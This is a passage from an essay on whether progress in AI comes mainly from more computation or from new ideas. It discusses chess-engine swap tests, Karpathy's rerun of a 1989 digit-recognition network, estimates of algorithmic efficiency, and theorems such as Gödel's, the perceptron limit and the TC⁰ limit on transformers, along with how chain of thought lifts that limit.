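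Brooks is right about convolution, and Sutton's own essay lists it among the few notions that modern vision systems keep. Brooks's stop sign example is weaker. A network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, and Brooks blames its lack of a built-in sense of how colours look under different light. The error shows that the network's training was not enough, but not that more varied training would fail too.

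Brooks expected cost to be a problem. He wrote that the doubling time for computation on a chip was stretching from one year towards twenty, and that only very large companies could afford to train many networks, which he did not consider a sustainable way to make progress. He was right about who could pay, but an Econlib essay points out that people who underestimated AI may have underestimated how much money would go into it, and that American private investment could exceed $100 billion a year. The essay concludes that computation and human insight are complements, as capital and labour are elsewhere in the economy. This fits the chess example, where a good guess about which move to try first lets a search do much more with the same computation.

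### The swap test

Programs and computers usually improve together, but a *swap test* can separate their effects. The experimenter runs the new program on the old computer and the old program on the new computer, then compares the results with those from the original pairings.

In 2021 the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean test on chess programs. His proposal, *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, asks how little computation a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware, and how much the old program needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. He wanted the memory to match the period too. He preferred to exclude endgame tables and learned rules produced with large modern computers, because a program that uses them on an old machine still benefits from modern computation.

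In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already tested a modern chess program at the speeds of older computers. He limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine in a game, and used old speed tests to convert the limits into millions of instructions per second (MIPS). He then simulated 10,000 matches against slower copies of the program and a series of older programs. He measured strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result of a match. Stockfish 8 rated about 3,400 on a modern computer and 2,850, Kasparov's level in 1997, at 68 MIPS, which is about the speed of a desktop computer with an Intel 486 processor sold in 1994.

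Moravec had put Deep Blue's search at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, so by these figures the newer program needed about 44,000 times less computation. Hippke himself estimates a factor of 100 to 1,000, but he compares Stockfish with the best programs on ordinary computers. His experiment slightly favors the newer program, because he held memory constant and a 486 would usually have had less. Still, either figure supports McCarthy's prediction that better programs would play equally well with far less computation, though not his view of how they would do it. One commenter on Christiano's proposal described the progress in chess as a slow accumulation of narrow tricks, which sounds nothing like the human mechanisms McCarthy had in mind. That progress also shows that built-in chess knowledge kept producing gains for longer than Sutton's lesson suggests, although neural-network programs can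 now outperform the conventional ones.

Hippke then tried old programs on new hardware, which proved harder. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that Rebel 6, from a series that was among the strongest for decades, lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish. Hippke could not tell from a total defeat how much more computation Rebel 6 would have needed, so he compared two more closely matched programs, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older program needed about 32 times as much computation to match the newer one. Over the same period, a good desktop processor became about eight times faster, so software contributed about five doublings and hardware about three.

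Hippke also ran the calculation in Elo points. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points with eight times the computation. That is half of the 379-point gap in a rating list that covers many programs, but only 30 per cent of the 631-point gap that Stockfish's developers found by playing its versions against each other. So hardware explains 30 to 50 per cent of the progress, depending on the rating list. He tested only games of 30 seconds or less.

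Christiano later used Hippke's measurements to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer championship. Modern software could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the computation Fritz used. Modern hardware would have made that computation well over a thousand times cheaper. By that measure, hardware had improved much more than software. But if the target is the standard of play in 2015, software matters far more, because the old programs hardly reach that standard even with more computation.

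### Old digits and new tricks

Andrej Karpathy did a related experiment on a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network had 9,760 adjustable numbers, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation. Karpathy rebuilt it 33 years later, and his laptop finished the training in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster. The original images had probably been lost, so he shrank similar ones from a later collection. He then added modern techniques while keeping the network about the same size. In the table, an error is a wrong answer on one of 2,007 digits that were not in the training set.

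| Version | Errors |
|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 4.09% |
| New rule for scoring mistakes in training | 4.38% |
| Also a newer procedure for adjusting the network | 3.59% |
| Also shifted copies of the images, with more training | 2.19% |
| Also *dropout* (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) and simpler artificial neurons | 1.59% |
| 1989 design with about seven times as many images | 2.74% |
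| All the new techniques and the extra images | 1.25% |

The new techniques removed about 60 per cent of the errors. They required almost four times as much training, which would have taken the 1989 workstation nearly 12 days, and LeCun's group could presumably have waited that long. Karpathy also checked whether the extra training explained the improvement by giving the original design more passes over the same images. Its results did not improve substantially. For that design and those images, more computation could not replace the missing ideas, although more data could replace some of them.

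After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought going much further would require a larger network and therefore a bigger computer. Several famous inventions made since 1989 didn't help him, because they mostly help to keep the training of much larger networks stable, so a researcher who thought of one in 1989 would have had little reason to keep it.

### How much progress comes from each

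In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement in performance in five fields: chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They also found that each equal gain in performance required multiplying the computation, so steady progress depended on exponential growth in computing power.

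In an earlier review, Katja Grace attributed more of the progress to algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that she found in 2013 that gains from better algorithms in several fields had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two thirds of the total. For chess and Go, she estimated what faster hardware should have added and credited software with the rest, including any gains that required both. Grace called her estimates optimistic, partly because people notice fast-moving problems more.

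For language models, researchers usually express algorithmic efficiency as a yearly saving in training computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

ability = k ln F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is the benefit from more of it, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

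The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share algorithms and data but were trained with different amounts of computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the central estimate of the yearly saving in training computation is exp(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

The estimate of the yearly saving is very uncertain. It is about fourfold with k from the Llama 2 family and about twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues give an overall range from 1, which would mean no saving, to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate was 9, with a range from 3 to 40. The estimates vary this much because the less a model family seems to gain from computation, the more of the observed progress the equation attributes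 to ideas. Estimating the contribution of ideas therefore requires first knowing how much computation contributed.

The equation also assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of computation for small models as for large ones. The researchers say they did not have enough data to test this in detail.

### Ideas that work better at scale

There is now some evidence against that assumption. An earlier study by Ho and others estimated that algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ideas were responsible. They took a small *Transformer*, the network design behind current language models, replaced its modern parts with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally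 well. Most replacements increased the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

They also found that the gains from individual ideas do not multiply. Multiplying them, including the gain from switching to the Transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured combined factor was 7.9. The amount of computation needed to replace an idea therefore depends on which other ideas a program already contains. Even with generous estimates from other studies for the ideas they did not test, the total factor was about 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

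To find the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and *LSTMs*, the older design that Transformers replaced from 2017, at different sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a low standard of prediction and 29 times more efficient at a higher one. By extending the two curves to the computation of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text added a factor of 3.7, which also grows with scale. Everything else they counted added about 2.6. The three factors multiply to roughly 3,400, and the two that grow with computation account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

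These figures involve a long extrapolation. None of the trained models had more than 30 million adjustable numbers, and a small error in the slope of a curve becomes a large error at 2023 scale. The researchers also admit that they may not have found the best way to train large LSTMs, in which case the Transformer's advantage is smaller. But they measured the increase from 8 to 29 directly, which shows that the computation needed to make up for lacking this idea was not fixed.

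Alpha-beta pruning behaves in the same way. At a depth of two moves, ideal pruning reduces 1,225 positions to 69, a factor of 18. At a depth of four the factor is about 600, and at 12 it is 900 million. The effect makes it impossible to divide progress neatly between ideas and computation. Suppose an early computer can score 2,500 final positions for each move and a later one can score 3.7 billion. They could look this many moves ahead:

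| | Early computer | Later computer |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 2 | 6 |
| Ideal pruning | 4 | 12 |

Together, the later computer and the pruning add ten moves. If the computer came first, it added four moves and the pruning added six. If the pruning came first, it added two moves and the computer added eight. The idea, pruning, therefore gets 60 per cent of the credit in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, although the programs and computers are the same. Four of the ten moves require both, so any percentage depends on how those four are assigned. This is also why Christiano got opposite answers for the standards of 1995 and 2015.

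The yearly rate of algorithmic progress has the same problem. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of larger and larger Transformers that all use one additional technique, worth a constant factor of two. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The series adds no new ideas after the start, so the apparent progress comes entirely from applying more computation to an old one. They estimate that at small scales a decade of better algorithms may have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the factor of 32 they credit to hardware over ten years.

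A figure for the yearly saving in training computation can also leave out added computation elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to *reasoning models*, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, was equivalent to using ten times the training computation. But those models need much more computation for every answer.

Scale-dependent ideas also make the dispute between missing-idea claims and resource claims harder to settle. An idea that helps only a little on a small computer, or even makes results worse, may be the best one available on a large computer. Researchers who can run only small experiments will probably discard it, and they may conclude that the field has run out of ideas. This lends support to Moravec's 1976 argument that people need faster machines to discover good methods as well as to run them.

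### When an idea has no price

We can estimate how much computation would replace a new idea only if the old method would eventually reach the required performance. A chess program that looks only one move ahead never does. Karpathy's small network came close to the same limit when more passes over the same images stopped helping.

Whether any amount of computation would be enough can depend on how broadly someone defines the old method. If it means LeCun's network of 9,760 numbers and its original images, extra training soon stops helping. If it means the 1989 recipe applied to a network of any size and any number of images, computation and data can do much more, and Karpathy's experiment doesn't show where the improvement would stop. People who disagree about whether today's language models need a new idea are often disagreeing about this definition, because one side has a particular model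 in mind and the other the whole recipe for making larger ones.

An idea that no amount of computation can replace is also easy to confuse with one that would take a very large amount to replace. Chess is a finite game, so beating Stockfish by full search would take a finite amount of computation, even though no computer will ever perform that much. Rebel's 1,000 defeats are consistent with it needing ten thousand times as much computation or ten trillion times as much. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, a commenter claimed that the Go program KataGo reaches a strong amateur level on a single processor core with almost no search, and that older programs cannot reach that level even on large clusters of computers. If that is right, replacing KataGo's ideas takes more computation than a large cluster can supply, but the amount could still be finite. The comparison also leaves out the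 computation used to train KataGo, which would have been implausible on the hardware of twenty years earlier.

Swap tests tend to miss the most important ideas, because an experimenter has to choose tasks that both methods can do. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compares programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true, running programs from 1996 to 2003 on a modern computer and recent programs on a computer from 1999. The organisers chose problems that were not entirely out of reach for the old programs or the old hardware. The comparison required this, but it excludes any problem that the old programs could not solve with any amount of computation. Chess has a similar bias. As another commenter told Christiano, it has an unusually long record of steady improvement, whereas in other fields a single paper can make an impossible task easy. Measurements of how much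 computation it takes to replace an idea therefore come mostly from tasks where computation was a workable substitute.

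## Proofs that more computation will not help

Unlike an experiment, a theorem can sometimes distinguish a task that needs a very large amount of computation from one that no amount would solve. It covers every program of some kind, including programs that nobody has written yet.

People use four kinds of theorem to argue that larger machines will not help with a task. Some show that no algorithm does the task. Others show that the data do not settle the answer, that the cost grows too fast for any budget, or that one design of machine cannot express the solution. Three questions help to establish what such a theorem has to do with real machines:

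1. Which methods does it cover?
2. What does it hold fixed?
3. Do people pass the test that machines supposedly fail?

If people can't do the task either, the theorem does not describe a difference between people and machines. If people can do it, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must not apply to them, and an engineer may be able to build a machine to which that assumption doesn't apply either.

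In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Michael Guerzhoy (2026) sorts arguments against language models in a similar way. He finds that surprisingly many amount to the claim that a model cannot learn an ability from a feasible amount of data, though many sound like claims about what no machine could ever do. He adds that even the arguments he can state mathematically are far from proven.

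### Gödel's theorem and the questions no machine can answer

Turing proved in the 1930s that every computer, even an idealised one with unlimited memory and time, fails to answer some questions correctly. Suppose machine M is meant to read a description of any machine and answer correctly whether that machine will ever reply "Yes". We can build a machine N that gives M a description of N itself, waits for the answer and then does the opposite. If M answers "Yes", N stays silent for ever, and if M answers "No", N replies "Yes", so M is wrong either way. If M never answers, N stays silent, so M has failed to give the correct answer, "No".

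Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931. Take any system F of axioms and rules that a machine could apply and that is rich enough for arithmetic. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. G amounts to the claim that F contains no proof of G. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from this in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that minds are not machines, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It runs roughly as follows:

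1. Suppose a machine could produce everything that a mathematician could ever prove about arithmetic, so that some system F captures it.
2. If F is consistent, F cannot prove G.
3. The mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The mathematician can therefore do something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.

Penrose concludes that the brain uses physical processes no computer can simulate, so his claim is about new physics rather than a missing algorithm.

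Turing had answered an earlier form of the argument in 1950. He accepted that every particular machine has limits, but pointed out that nobody had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of them. People feel superior when a machine gets its critical question wrong, yet they often give wrong answers themselves, and they have outdone only that one machine. He added that there might be people cleverer than any given machine, "but then again there might be other machines cleverer again".

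The third step also has a weakness. A mathematician can prove only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and for the usual systems F can prove that too. To drop the "if", the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. Nobody knows this about a system that includes everything a person would ever accept about arithmetic. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic from which arithmetic would follow, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that it contained a contradiction. If we let people assume without proof that a system is consistent, we should let a machine do the same, and then it can assert G as well.

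These theorems cover every algorithm, including those that nobody has thought of. But they assume a very strict standard, that a single machine must answer infinitely many questions without a mistake. There is no evidence that people meet this standard. For any finite list of yes-or-no questions, some program gives all the right answers, if only by storing them in a table. So no benchmark with a fixed set of questions can be uncomputable, though finding the right program may still be very hard.

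### What watching cannot settle

Thomas relied on the *causal hierarchy theorem* when he argued that observation alone does not reveal causes. Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved it in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). The computer scientist Judea Pearl had divided questions about causes into three levels: what we see, what happens if we act, and what would have happened if we had acted differently. According to the theorem, for almost all causal systems, complete knowledge at one level does not determine the answers at the next.

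A penny and a dime sit in a sealed case with a window. Both coins land every minute and always match, with heads and tails equally common. In one version, the penny lands at random and a mechanism turns the dime to match it. In the other, a hidden coin determines how both land. Somebody now opens the case and places the penny heads up.

| | Chance of heads on the dime when the penny lands heads | Chance of heads on the dime when somebody sets the penny to heads |
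|---|---|---|
| The penny sets the dime | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden coin sets both | 100% | 50% |

Nobody can tell the two cases apart by watching the tosses, because any particular record of n matching tosses has probability (1/2)ⁿ in both. Neither a longer record nor a more powerful computer would help.

A few experiments can show whether the penny or a hidden coin controls the dime. If somebody sets the penny to heads and the dime lands tails, the penny does not control the dime. If somebody sets the penny to heads ten times and the dime lands heads every time, a hidden coin would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing that result. No amount of computation could distinguish the two explanations without such experiments, so more computation is the wrong resource to add here.

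Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose the penny and a hidden coin both land at random. In one setup, the dime copies the hidden coin. In another, it shows heads when the penny and the hidden coin match, and tails when they differ. Whatever anyone does to the penny, the dime comes up heads half the time in both setups. Now suppose the penny and the dime have both landed heads. If the penny had landed tails instead, the dime would still have shown heads in the first setup but tails in the second. No experiment on the penny and the dime can determine which would have happened, so somebody has to open the case or already know how such cases work.

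The theorem covers every method of learning and holds the data fixed. People fail the test too if they can only watch.

Machines can escape this limit as people do, by reading about experiments or carrying them out. A language model only reads during its basic training, but much of what it reads describes actions. A medical journal that reports what happened when doctors gave a drug to half of their patients, chosen at random, contains the result of an experiment. Matej Zečević and colleagues reply in *Causal Parrots* (2023) that a model may merely repeat causal facts it found in text, without being able to work out new ones. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how well the model reasons, which the theorem does not address. The theorem also does not identify which facts are missing from text, so it cannot by itself support Yann LeCun's claim that text leaves out facts about objects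 on a table.

A machine can also act, and it can learn to do so by passive imitation. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained programs only to imitate an expert who ran experiments. The programs later ran their own experiments and used the results to identify causes they had not met in training. Guerzhoy reads Pearl's doubts about language models as a claim about learning, because Pearl gives no argument that such models cannot represent causes.

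### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Computer scientists call a task *tractable* if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n of the input, such as n³. If the time doubles whenever n grows by one, faster machines help very little. For example, a task that needs 2ⁿ operations takes about 40,000 years at n = 100 on a machine that does 10¹⁸ operations a second. A machine a thousand times faster could reach only about n = 110 in the same time.

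Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who has perfect records of how people behave in different situations and may use any method, including methods from the future. The engineer is looking for a program A that can be described in at most K binary digits. For each situation s, people might show any of the behaviours in a set B_s, out of all the possible behaviours B. The program has to satisfy:

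Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

If ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours suit each situation, blind guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do a little better. This margin, ε(n), may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/n. The engineer does not have to succeed every time, and van Rooij and colleagues guarantee that a suitable program exists.

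The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each consisting of n binary digits and a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

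Van Rooij and colleagues then suppose that the engineer has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. They give the method the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the digits as situations and the labels as behaviours. They test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this many times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect one must exist, and if not, there is almost certainly none. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists assume, without proof, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution. If they are right, no such method can exist.

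They conclude from this that any system engineers build within the next few decades or so will be a "decoy", and that people who find a system very human-like have not tested it critically enough. The second claim makes their position hard to test, because every apparent success then counts as a fault in the testing.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof requires a learner that works on any collection of examples a fast program could generate, while an engineer only needs one that works on human behaviour. Such a learner might fail completely on the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction. The proof then shows only that some simple rules are hard to learn from examples, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

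Human behaviour is far from an arbitrary set of examples. People who play chess mostly make legal moves, and that alone rules out most of the ways their moves could depend on the position. Guerzhoy compares the proof to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that general type are hard. Some puzzles of that type have a structure that makes them easy, so one has to examine each puzzle to know whether it is hard.

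Guerzhoy also points out that the mathematics would not change if we replaced human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet's pictures are limited in size, whereas the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy's other example avoids this objection. The same substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to separate bright images from dark ones, which is easy for images of any size. So something must be wrong with the step from the proof to the claim about people.

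Van Rooij and colleagues have a possible defence. They hold that a person with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour would include some rules that are hard to learn, such as scrambling a message with a secret code. Guerzhoy doubts that people can follow arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, a record of the intermediate steps might make the rule much easier to learn. If the record leaves out something essential, such as the key to the code, learning becomes impossible, but this is uninteresting because another person could not crack the code from those examples either.

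Gyges makes a looser version of the objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*. According to Gyges, van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations, too many for any machine to learn. Gyges replies that nearly all of these are nonsense, and that a phone's autocorrect beats chance without checking every possible word. The reply works against an argument from the size of the number, but it does not describe the proof fairly. The proof covers cases in which a short, perfect rule exists, and shows that finding the rule can be hard even then.

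Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper. In the same year, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeated the original conclusion in stronger terms, predicting that the Sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. Its argument is the same, so Guerzhoy's objection applies to it too. He accepts, however, that human behaviour may turn out to be intractable to learn.

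In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also points out that a physical process on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, he argues, then either the usual assumption about NP-hard problems is false or something astronomically unlikely happened here. He leaves out a third possibility, which his earlier paper supports, that human intelligence is an easy case of a problem that is hard in general. Defenders of the intractability argument cannot accept that possibility, because producing human intelligence might then be easy for an engineer too.

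The theorem covers all methods of learning, but it allows the collection of examples to be as hard to learn from as possible. People appear to pass the relevant test, since every child learns human-like behaviour in a few years. If children can do this because evolution gave them a head start, engineers could try to supply a similar one. Guerzhoy mentions convolutional networks as an example for images.

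Even a correct proof would not show that an idea is missing. Trying every program of up to K bits is possible in principle, but it would take more computation than anyone could ever supply. Because the theorem also covers future methods, new ideas would help no more than new machines.

### Perceptrons and parity

A theorem about one design of machine is much easier to prove, and much easier to apply to the wrong thing. A single-layer *perceptron*, an early kind of neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. The weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

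- 0 ≤ θ, so that it answers "no" when both inputs are 0
- w₁ > θ, so that it answers "yes" to the first input alone
- w₂ > θ, so that it answers "yes" to the second input alone
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ, so that it answers "no" when both inputs are 1

The second and third conditions give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the fourth condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so a faster computer could not find them.

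This is the smallest case of *parity*, the task of deciding whether an odd number of inputs are 1. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied it in *Perceptrons* (1969). They let the machine use more elaborate units, each of which could examine part of a picture before the weighted vote. They proved that such a machine can determine the parity of the black points only if at least one unit examines the whole picture. They found a related limit for telling whether a drawn figure is in one piece.

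One extra layer removes the limit on parity. The layer has n units, and unit j switches on if at least j of the n inputs are 1. The output adds up the units with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, which gives 1 if an odd number of inputs are on and 0 if an even number are. For example, three active inputs switch on the first three units, so the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and a fourth brings it to 0.

Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers, but suspected that extending their research to such networks would be "sterile". The theorem did not support this guess. Researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised *backpropagation*, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly, and they used it to train networks on parity.

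The perceptron theorem covers only one design, a network fixed at a single layer. People can tell whether the number of dots on a page is odd or even, but with forty or so dots most of us have to count. We can only tell whether a tangled line is in one piece by following it. We succeed at both tasks by taking more steps, which a single-layer network cannot do.

A similar risk arises today when people compare language models with *n-gram models*, which predict the next word from a fixed number of previous words. Guerzhoy points out that an n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length. He thinks the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues applied to language models in 2021, relies on this comparison. If the comparison were exact, the limit would also apply to language models, but we cannot infer anything about transformers from a limit on n-gram models alone.

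### A limit on transformers that answer at once

Transformers have a limit of their own. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the words at once. Computer scientists describe what this design can compute by comparing it with a *circuit*, a network of simple gates in which signals never loop back. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through from input to output.

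The class *TC⁰* contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input gets.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- Each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, and can take any number of inputs.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC⁰ if it has to answer at once. They assume that the number of digits in its internal calculations grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is generous compared with real models. Neither longer training nor wider layers would remove the limit. They suggest that it comes from the parallelism that makes transformers practical, and that any design that is equally easy to run in parallel should have similar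 weaknesses.

The two-step method for parity works in TC⁰, and so does multiplication, so this theorem cannot explain why language models were bad at long multiplication. A problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is working out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person does this easily by keeping track of the current order and updating it after each instruction. Mathematicians know a shortcut of fixed depth for four cups but have found none for five, and David Barrington's work in the 1980s implies that a five-cup shortcut would make TC⁰ equal to NC¹, a class that most experts believe is larger.

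"Probably" is necessary here because nobody has proved that the classes differ. Even if they do, the limit applies only when inputs can grow without bound. A circuit can combine instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one result remains. Each additional round doubles the length of the list it can handle, so ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 instructions and 20 for about a million. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can handle problems of this kind if their depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A deep model may therefore be able to handle every list of instructions it is given in practice.

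### How chain of thought lifts the limit

The TC⁰ theorem also assumes that the transformer answers without writing anything down first. A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs all its layers again for each new word. In the cups example, it can write down the order after each instruction, so it only has to make one rearrangement at a time. The number of operations it can perform one after another therefore grows with the length of the text, even though the number of layers stays the same.

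Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. Roughly, the model computes one gate at a time and writes down each result for later steps to use. They also trained small transformers on several tasks, including rearranging five objects, and found that allowing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for models with few layers.

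In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the number of steps a model writes affects which problems it can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

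These gains depend on doing the extra work in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) studies transformers with blank positions added to their input, which give them more room to calculate but no extra steps in sequence. When the number of blanks can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Two models could therefore perform the same number of operations, and only the one that writes step by step would get past this limit.

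In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Yuxi Liu, Konpat Preechakul and colleagues argue that many important tasks, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and planning, require long sequences of dependent steps, so developers should increase serial computation rather than only add processors. They also warn that repetition alone is not enough. Under their assumptions, a *diffusion model* built on a fixed-depth network cannot solve inherently serial problems, even though it starts from random noise and refines it over many rounds.

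The hypothesis is plausible for exact simulation but harder to establish for everyday tasks. Proofs that a problem is inherently serial usually depend on an unproven assumption, and they apply to finding exact answers to the hardest versions of the problem. People catch a ball without simulating its flight step by step. Planning and reasoning may have similar approximate shortcuts, and no theorem rules them out.

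If a task does need a long sequence of steps, the practical problem is time. A model that writes 100 words per second takes nearly three hours to write a million, and adding another data centre will not speed up that sequence. Moravec had the same problem with his robot-mapping program on the Connection Machine.

A network that can express a solution may still fail to learn it. Li, Merrill and their co-authors prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about sceptical arguments in general. Because neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, he usually interprets the claim that a language model lacks one as a claim about what the model can learn from its data.

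### Which theorems support a missing-idea claim

The perceptron and TC⁰ theorems prove that a popular method cannot do a simple task at any size. They show that someone has chosen the wrong design, or is adding parallel computation where the task needs more steps in sequence. They are the easiest of these proofs to mistake for evidence of a missing idea, but an ordinary program of a few lines can compute parity or keep track of five cups. In 1969 researchers also lacked a good way to train networks with several layers, but the perceptron theorem did not show this.

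The causal hierarchy theorem supports a resource claim, that the machine lacks the right data. An argument from the theorem that an idea is missing would also have to show that machines cannot use experiments even when they can read about them or run them.

Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem assumes that people can do something no algorithm can, and the intractability argument of van Rooij and colleagues assumes that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. Both premises are contested, and nobody has established either. If either were true, a new algorithm would help no more than a larger computer, which is a stronger conclusion than that an idea is missing.

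To support the claim that a task people can do requires a new idea, a theorem would have to cover all known methods and allow them the data, tools and working time that people have. None of these theorems does that, so evidence that a new idea is needed has to come mainly from experiments.

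## How to read results when computation is increased

The most direct test of a resource claim is to keep the method the same and increase one resource. An experimenter trains a network with some amount of computation, then ten times as much, then a hundred times as much, and measures the error each time. Plotting performance against the resource gives a *scaling curve*. If the curve is regular, the experimenter can extend it to the pass mark, read off how much computation the method would need, and compare that with the budget. The method may include a rule for enlarging the network as computation grows, but the experimenter must fix that rule beforehand and use the same test throughout.

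In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) has an invented sceptic and an invented believer argue about such an extrapolation. The sceptic estimates from rough scaling curves that a language model would need about 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper as well as a person, and 100,000 times more data than there seems to be. The believer answers that a bigger internet would then have been enough to produce a human-level mind. Here both accept the same curve, and both can be right, because this is an over-budget case. The sceptic also raises a separate objection about the shape of the curve, doubting that it continues and saying that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon.

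### Floor, constant and exponent

Many scaling curves roughly follow this formula, at least over part of their range:

error = E + k·C^(−a)

C is the computation, and E is the *floor*, the error that remains however much computation the method gets. The rest of the error shrinks as C grows. The *constant* k sets the starting size of that part, and the *exponent* a sets how fast it shrinks.

If E is zero, halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times the computation. That is about 10 times for a = 0.3, 1,000 times for a = 0.1, and a million times (2²⁰) for a = 0.05. At a = 0.05, halving the error twice takes about a trillion times the computation, so even a curve that falls in a perfectly regular way can be useless in practice.

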